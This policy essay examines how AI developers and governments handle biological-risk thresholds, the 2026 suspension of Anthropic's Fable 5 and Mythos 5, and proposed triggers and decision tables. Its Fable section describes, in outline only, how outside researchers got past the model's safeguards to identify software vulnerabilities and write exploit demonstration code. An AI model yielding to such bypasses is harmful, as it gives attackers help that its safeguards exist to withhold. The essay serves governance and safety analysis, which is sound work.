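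A company has no seat at the Convention, so it would normally speak at a side event or work through its government's delegation. Government institutes can do more, such as training experts from developing countries. Sponsors paid for 33 of these experts to attend the working group's August session in Geneva. If UK AISI or the EU AI Office ran a one-day workshop alongside a similar meeting, the experts could test an openly available model on harmless laboratory questions and practise interpreting the results. They would then know to ask a developer which version it had tested and whether it had counted refusals as wrong answers.

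## Turning test results into decisions

A test result leads to action only if someone has the authority to act on it. The usual process has three steps: setting a threshold before the test, judging afterwards whether the model has crossed it, and carrying out a response. The response could be to strengthen safeguards, limit access to vetted users, delay the release or notify a government. For biology, American developers take most of these steps themselves, under policies they wrote and can change.

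### What three companies have promised

The table compares the biological thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | "Tracked" level: helps people with low to medium resources enough to risk significant harm |
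| Response | Strong safeguards before release, and tighter security | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security | Review the remaining risk before release |
| Higher threshold | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon at least as bad as COVID-19 | "Critical" level: helps the same people enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
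| Response | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Also write a safety case and protect the model's weights better |
| Final decision | Company leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An internal governance body |

Google's critical level concerns people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical, and Google has no separate biological threshold for experts who invent new threats. Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in July 2026 that Google had not reached its critical level and would not launch a model that did unless appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether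 Google's models were less capable or its threshold was harder to reach.

The responses differ even more. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that crosses its higher threshold, while Anthropic promises mainly to apply its existing protections more widely. Anthropic recommends a stricter industry-wide standard, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards. But it says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone, because a company that paused might let less careful competitors set the pace.

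How a company handles unclear evidence matters a great deal. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a good rule for biology, where proof can take months. Google uses alert thresholds that should give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether other public models already offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards.

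Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its higher biological threshold on 26 May, two weeks before a major launch, to "better track the threat model of concern". There is no sign in its change log that the launch prompted the revision, but a developer that changes a threshold so close to a launch should publish how the new model performs against both versions.

Companies consider outside findings when making these decisions, but the findings don't determine the outcome. OpenAI counts third-party evaluations as additional evidence, and Google consults outsiders where it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic has a more detailed procedure, in which independent reviewers receive an almost complete risk report and publish comments on it, ideally within 30 days. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this review, which is required only either when a model can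 automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for it.

The promises to inform governments are narrow too. Google "aims" to share information if a model at its critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. By then, officials would have little chance to prepare. OpenAI says it will report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, all three companies must also send the AI Office a risk report, but the US government has no equivalent right. In June 2026, just after a government order had forced its two newest models offline, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and let officials test its fixes.

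*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored earlier versions of 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. Google has improved its policy since then, but an independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

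### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government acting on a finding about a frontier model concerned cyberattacks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable was for the public, while Mythos was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the government's letter, and S&P Global (2026) covers later testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. "Documented" means that someone directly involved has said it publicly or that a news organisation has seen the document.

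| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | The US government, UK AISI and private testers attacked Fable's safeguards | Documented by Anthropic |
| Before launch | The government approved the release | Reported, from one unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | Documented |
| By 12 June | Officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards | Documented by Anthropic |
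| By 12 June | Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the administration | Reported; Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide | Documented; Reuters saw the letter |
| 12 June | The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply | Reported |
| Between 12 and 30 June | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Documented by Anthropic, without a date or CAISI's results |
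| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos again | Documented |
| 30 June | The department withdrew its order | Documented |
| 1 July | Fable returned to the public | Documented |

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass worked but gave attackers no new capabilities.

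Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the danger differently in his letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. That is compatible with a worry about a jailbreak, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details. At first, the company had only verbal evidence from officials and a report that it believed had prompted the order. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the order covered its own foreign employees, so it switched the models off for everyone.

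Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

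Kessler told Congress in July that the order had rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler said this work belonged to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI apparently thought well of even the old safeguards. CAISI may have formed that opinion only after the order, or officials may have relied on something else. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a written finding.

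The legal basis was also doubtful. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and others doubted that it covers a model people use remotely. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called this use of export law unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. If a government relied on the same power in a biological emergency, a court might block the order.

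### What carries over to biology

Anthropic had already restricted Fable's answers on biology at launch, without any government order. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company used a filter to send almost all biology questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. In August it narrowed the filter, which reduced the number of questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the newly permitted questions concerned health and education, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

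The next version was better at biology but still fell short of the higher threshold, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic kept research biology restricted for the public and began opening it to vetted scientists through a programme developed with the US government. This is a better approach for biology than the June order, because the company started with a broad restriction and relaxed it as its filters improved. The broad restriction also meant that, for weeks, even people with simple medical questions often got a weaker model.

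Checking a biological jailbreak would probably take longer than checking Amazon's, because biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer would work, and testing the answer in a laboratory could be unsafe.

After the shutdown, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much new capability a jailbreak gives, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. A biological version should give less weight to the number of tasks, because a narrow jailbreak that solves the one step an attacker cannot manage may be worse than a broad one that unlocks textbook material.

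Nationality is also a poor basis for restricting biological help, because an attacker could be a citizen. As worded, the June order would have locked out UK AISI's foreign testers along with everyone else. An emergency order about biology should exempt named government evaluators, or allies could lose access just when a developer needs them to check a fix. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the episode showed allied users that they could lose a frontier model overnight. It contrasts the classified criteria in the president's June order on frontier models with the EU AI Office's powers, which rest on published law.

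Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a statutory agency with a wider choice of responses:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would repair the fault and monitor use.
- For moderate uplift, it could release the model with narrower access and better logging.
- For a high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass, the agency would require temporary restrictions and repairs.
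- For an acute threat, it would issue an emergency order and start a classified review.

Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review, followed by a written decision within 30 days. In biology, 72 hours is enough to reproduce a jailbreak and have specialists read the answers, but not to find out whether a novice could use them. The agency would also have to resist political pressure, and Rasser accepts that CAISI is currently too exposed to it. Fixed terms for its leaders and a requirement to publish findings would help, though neither would guarantee good judgement.

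### Standing arrangements and agreed triggers

SecureBio argues that governments should build their arrangements before a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model crosses into dangerous biological capability. It points out that Mythos's limited early release, which gave defenders time to prepare, depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. It proposes that:

- the government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and offer some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix what it finds
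- federal incentives support the development of standard tests
- developers keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default

Using the government's buying power is practical because it would reach most leading developers without a general licensing law. The legal protection is riskier, since a company could earn it by passing an easy test. SecureBio would gain from the first two proposals because it builds and runs such tests. The bigger gap, which SecureBio acknowledges, is that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

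Raj Panjabi focuses on that gap in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). He recalls an alert in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and waited. If they had seen sustained transmission, they would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

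Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each with an action attached:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Have independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
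| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Expand screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

Agreeing on triggers in advance protects against both panic and delay, and the flu case is a persuasive example. But most of the actions in the table would come too late if governments waited for the trigger. Evaluators would rely on independent testing to discover that novices were solving expert problems, and without tracing, a supplier might not know that AI had designed a sequence. Governments should therefore put these measures in place beforehand and attach a further response to each trigger, such as restricting a capability to vetted users. SecureBio's proposals are thus a necessary first step toward Panjabi's.

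Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap. In October 2026 President Trump and several AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on.

### Setting a line when risk rises by degrees

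The flu comparison is weak because sustained transmission is a recognisable event, while biological uplift grows a little with each model. Informed people already disagree about how far it has gone. Panjabi cites Bill Gates as saying that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks in 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on the subject, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may mean different thresholds.

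A trigger can still work without a natural boundary. Speed limits work, although driving at 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. Everyone needs to know the limit beforehand, and the response needs to be proportionate. It also helps to act before the limit is reached, as OpenAI did in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

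The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the limit. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task without AI, and that five successive models raise this to 14%, 18%, 22%, 26% and 30%. A rule that calls for action when a model beats the best earlier model by at least five points would never apply, because each model adds only four. A rule that calls for action at ten points above the original 10% would first apply to the third model.

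OpenAI measures its High threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines keep gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed, but they protect less if a company then accepts the remaining risk because its competitors are no safer. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. In June, it was reasonable to defend Fable on the grounds that other models could do the same, but every developer could use that argument to justify the next small increase in biological risk.

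### An illustrative decision table

In this invented case, a new model outscores experts on computer tasks. The latest laboratory trial found no uplift, but it used an older model and was too small to rule out a moderate effect, much like the largest trial so far. Two evaluators each judge whether they can rule out meaningful help to novices from the new model. They agree if neither can rule it out and disagree if only one can.

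The safeguards count as strong if they block at least 95% of the most dangerous questions in a set the developer has not seen, and if testers with ordinary accounts find no serious jailbreak that still works after repairs. Otherwise they count as weak. The figures and deadlines are illustrations, not official standards.

| Evaluators | Safeguards | Release | Next step | Notice to the lead government agency |
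|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Strong | Release, with research biology for vetted users only | Start a laboratory trial of this model; repeat the safeguard tests monthly | Full results before release |
| Agree | Weak | Delay, or release with almost all biology blocked | Repair and retest before allowing more | Within 24 hours |
| Disagree | Strong | Release, with only the most dangerous topics blocked | Rerun the tests with shared settings; ask a third reviewer to report within two weeks | Both opinions before release |
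| Disagree | Weak | Delay for up to 14 days | Repair the safeguards and settle the dispute; if it continues, act as if the evaluators agreed | Within 24 hours |

The decision to release a model depends more on the state of its safeguards than on the evaluators' disagreement. A developer can often improve a filter within days or weeks, while the evaluators may need a new laboratory trial to settle their dispute. Delaying every disputed model until a trial is finished would keep useful tools from doctors and researchers for months, even when the safeguards work well.

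A model with downloadable weights always belongs in one of the "weak" rows, because users can remove its safeguards. They could also remove a block on biology questions, so if the evaluators agree, the developer should keep the weights private.

If a later laboratory trial found clear uplift, the disagreement about scores on computer-based tests would no longer matter. The developer would then be justified in limiting help with research biology to vetted users if its safeguards were strong. If they were weak, it would be justified in withdrawing that help from everyone until the repaired safeguards passed a retest. If a large trial ruled out meaningful uplift, the developer could reopen help with ordinary research biology to the public, at least until it had a clearly stronger model.

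Whoever adopts such a table should name the person who can impose each restriction and set a date when the restriction ends. Rasser proposes that government orders lapse unless officials produce an independently validated finding within 30 days. That is a sound protection against arbitrary orders, but 30 days is too short for a laboratory trial. For biology, officials should be able to renew a restriction without proving that the danger is real, as long as they show in writing that independent evaluators still can't rule it out.
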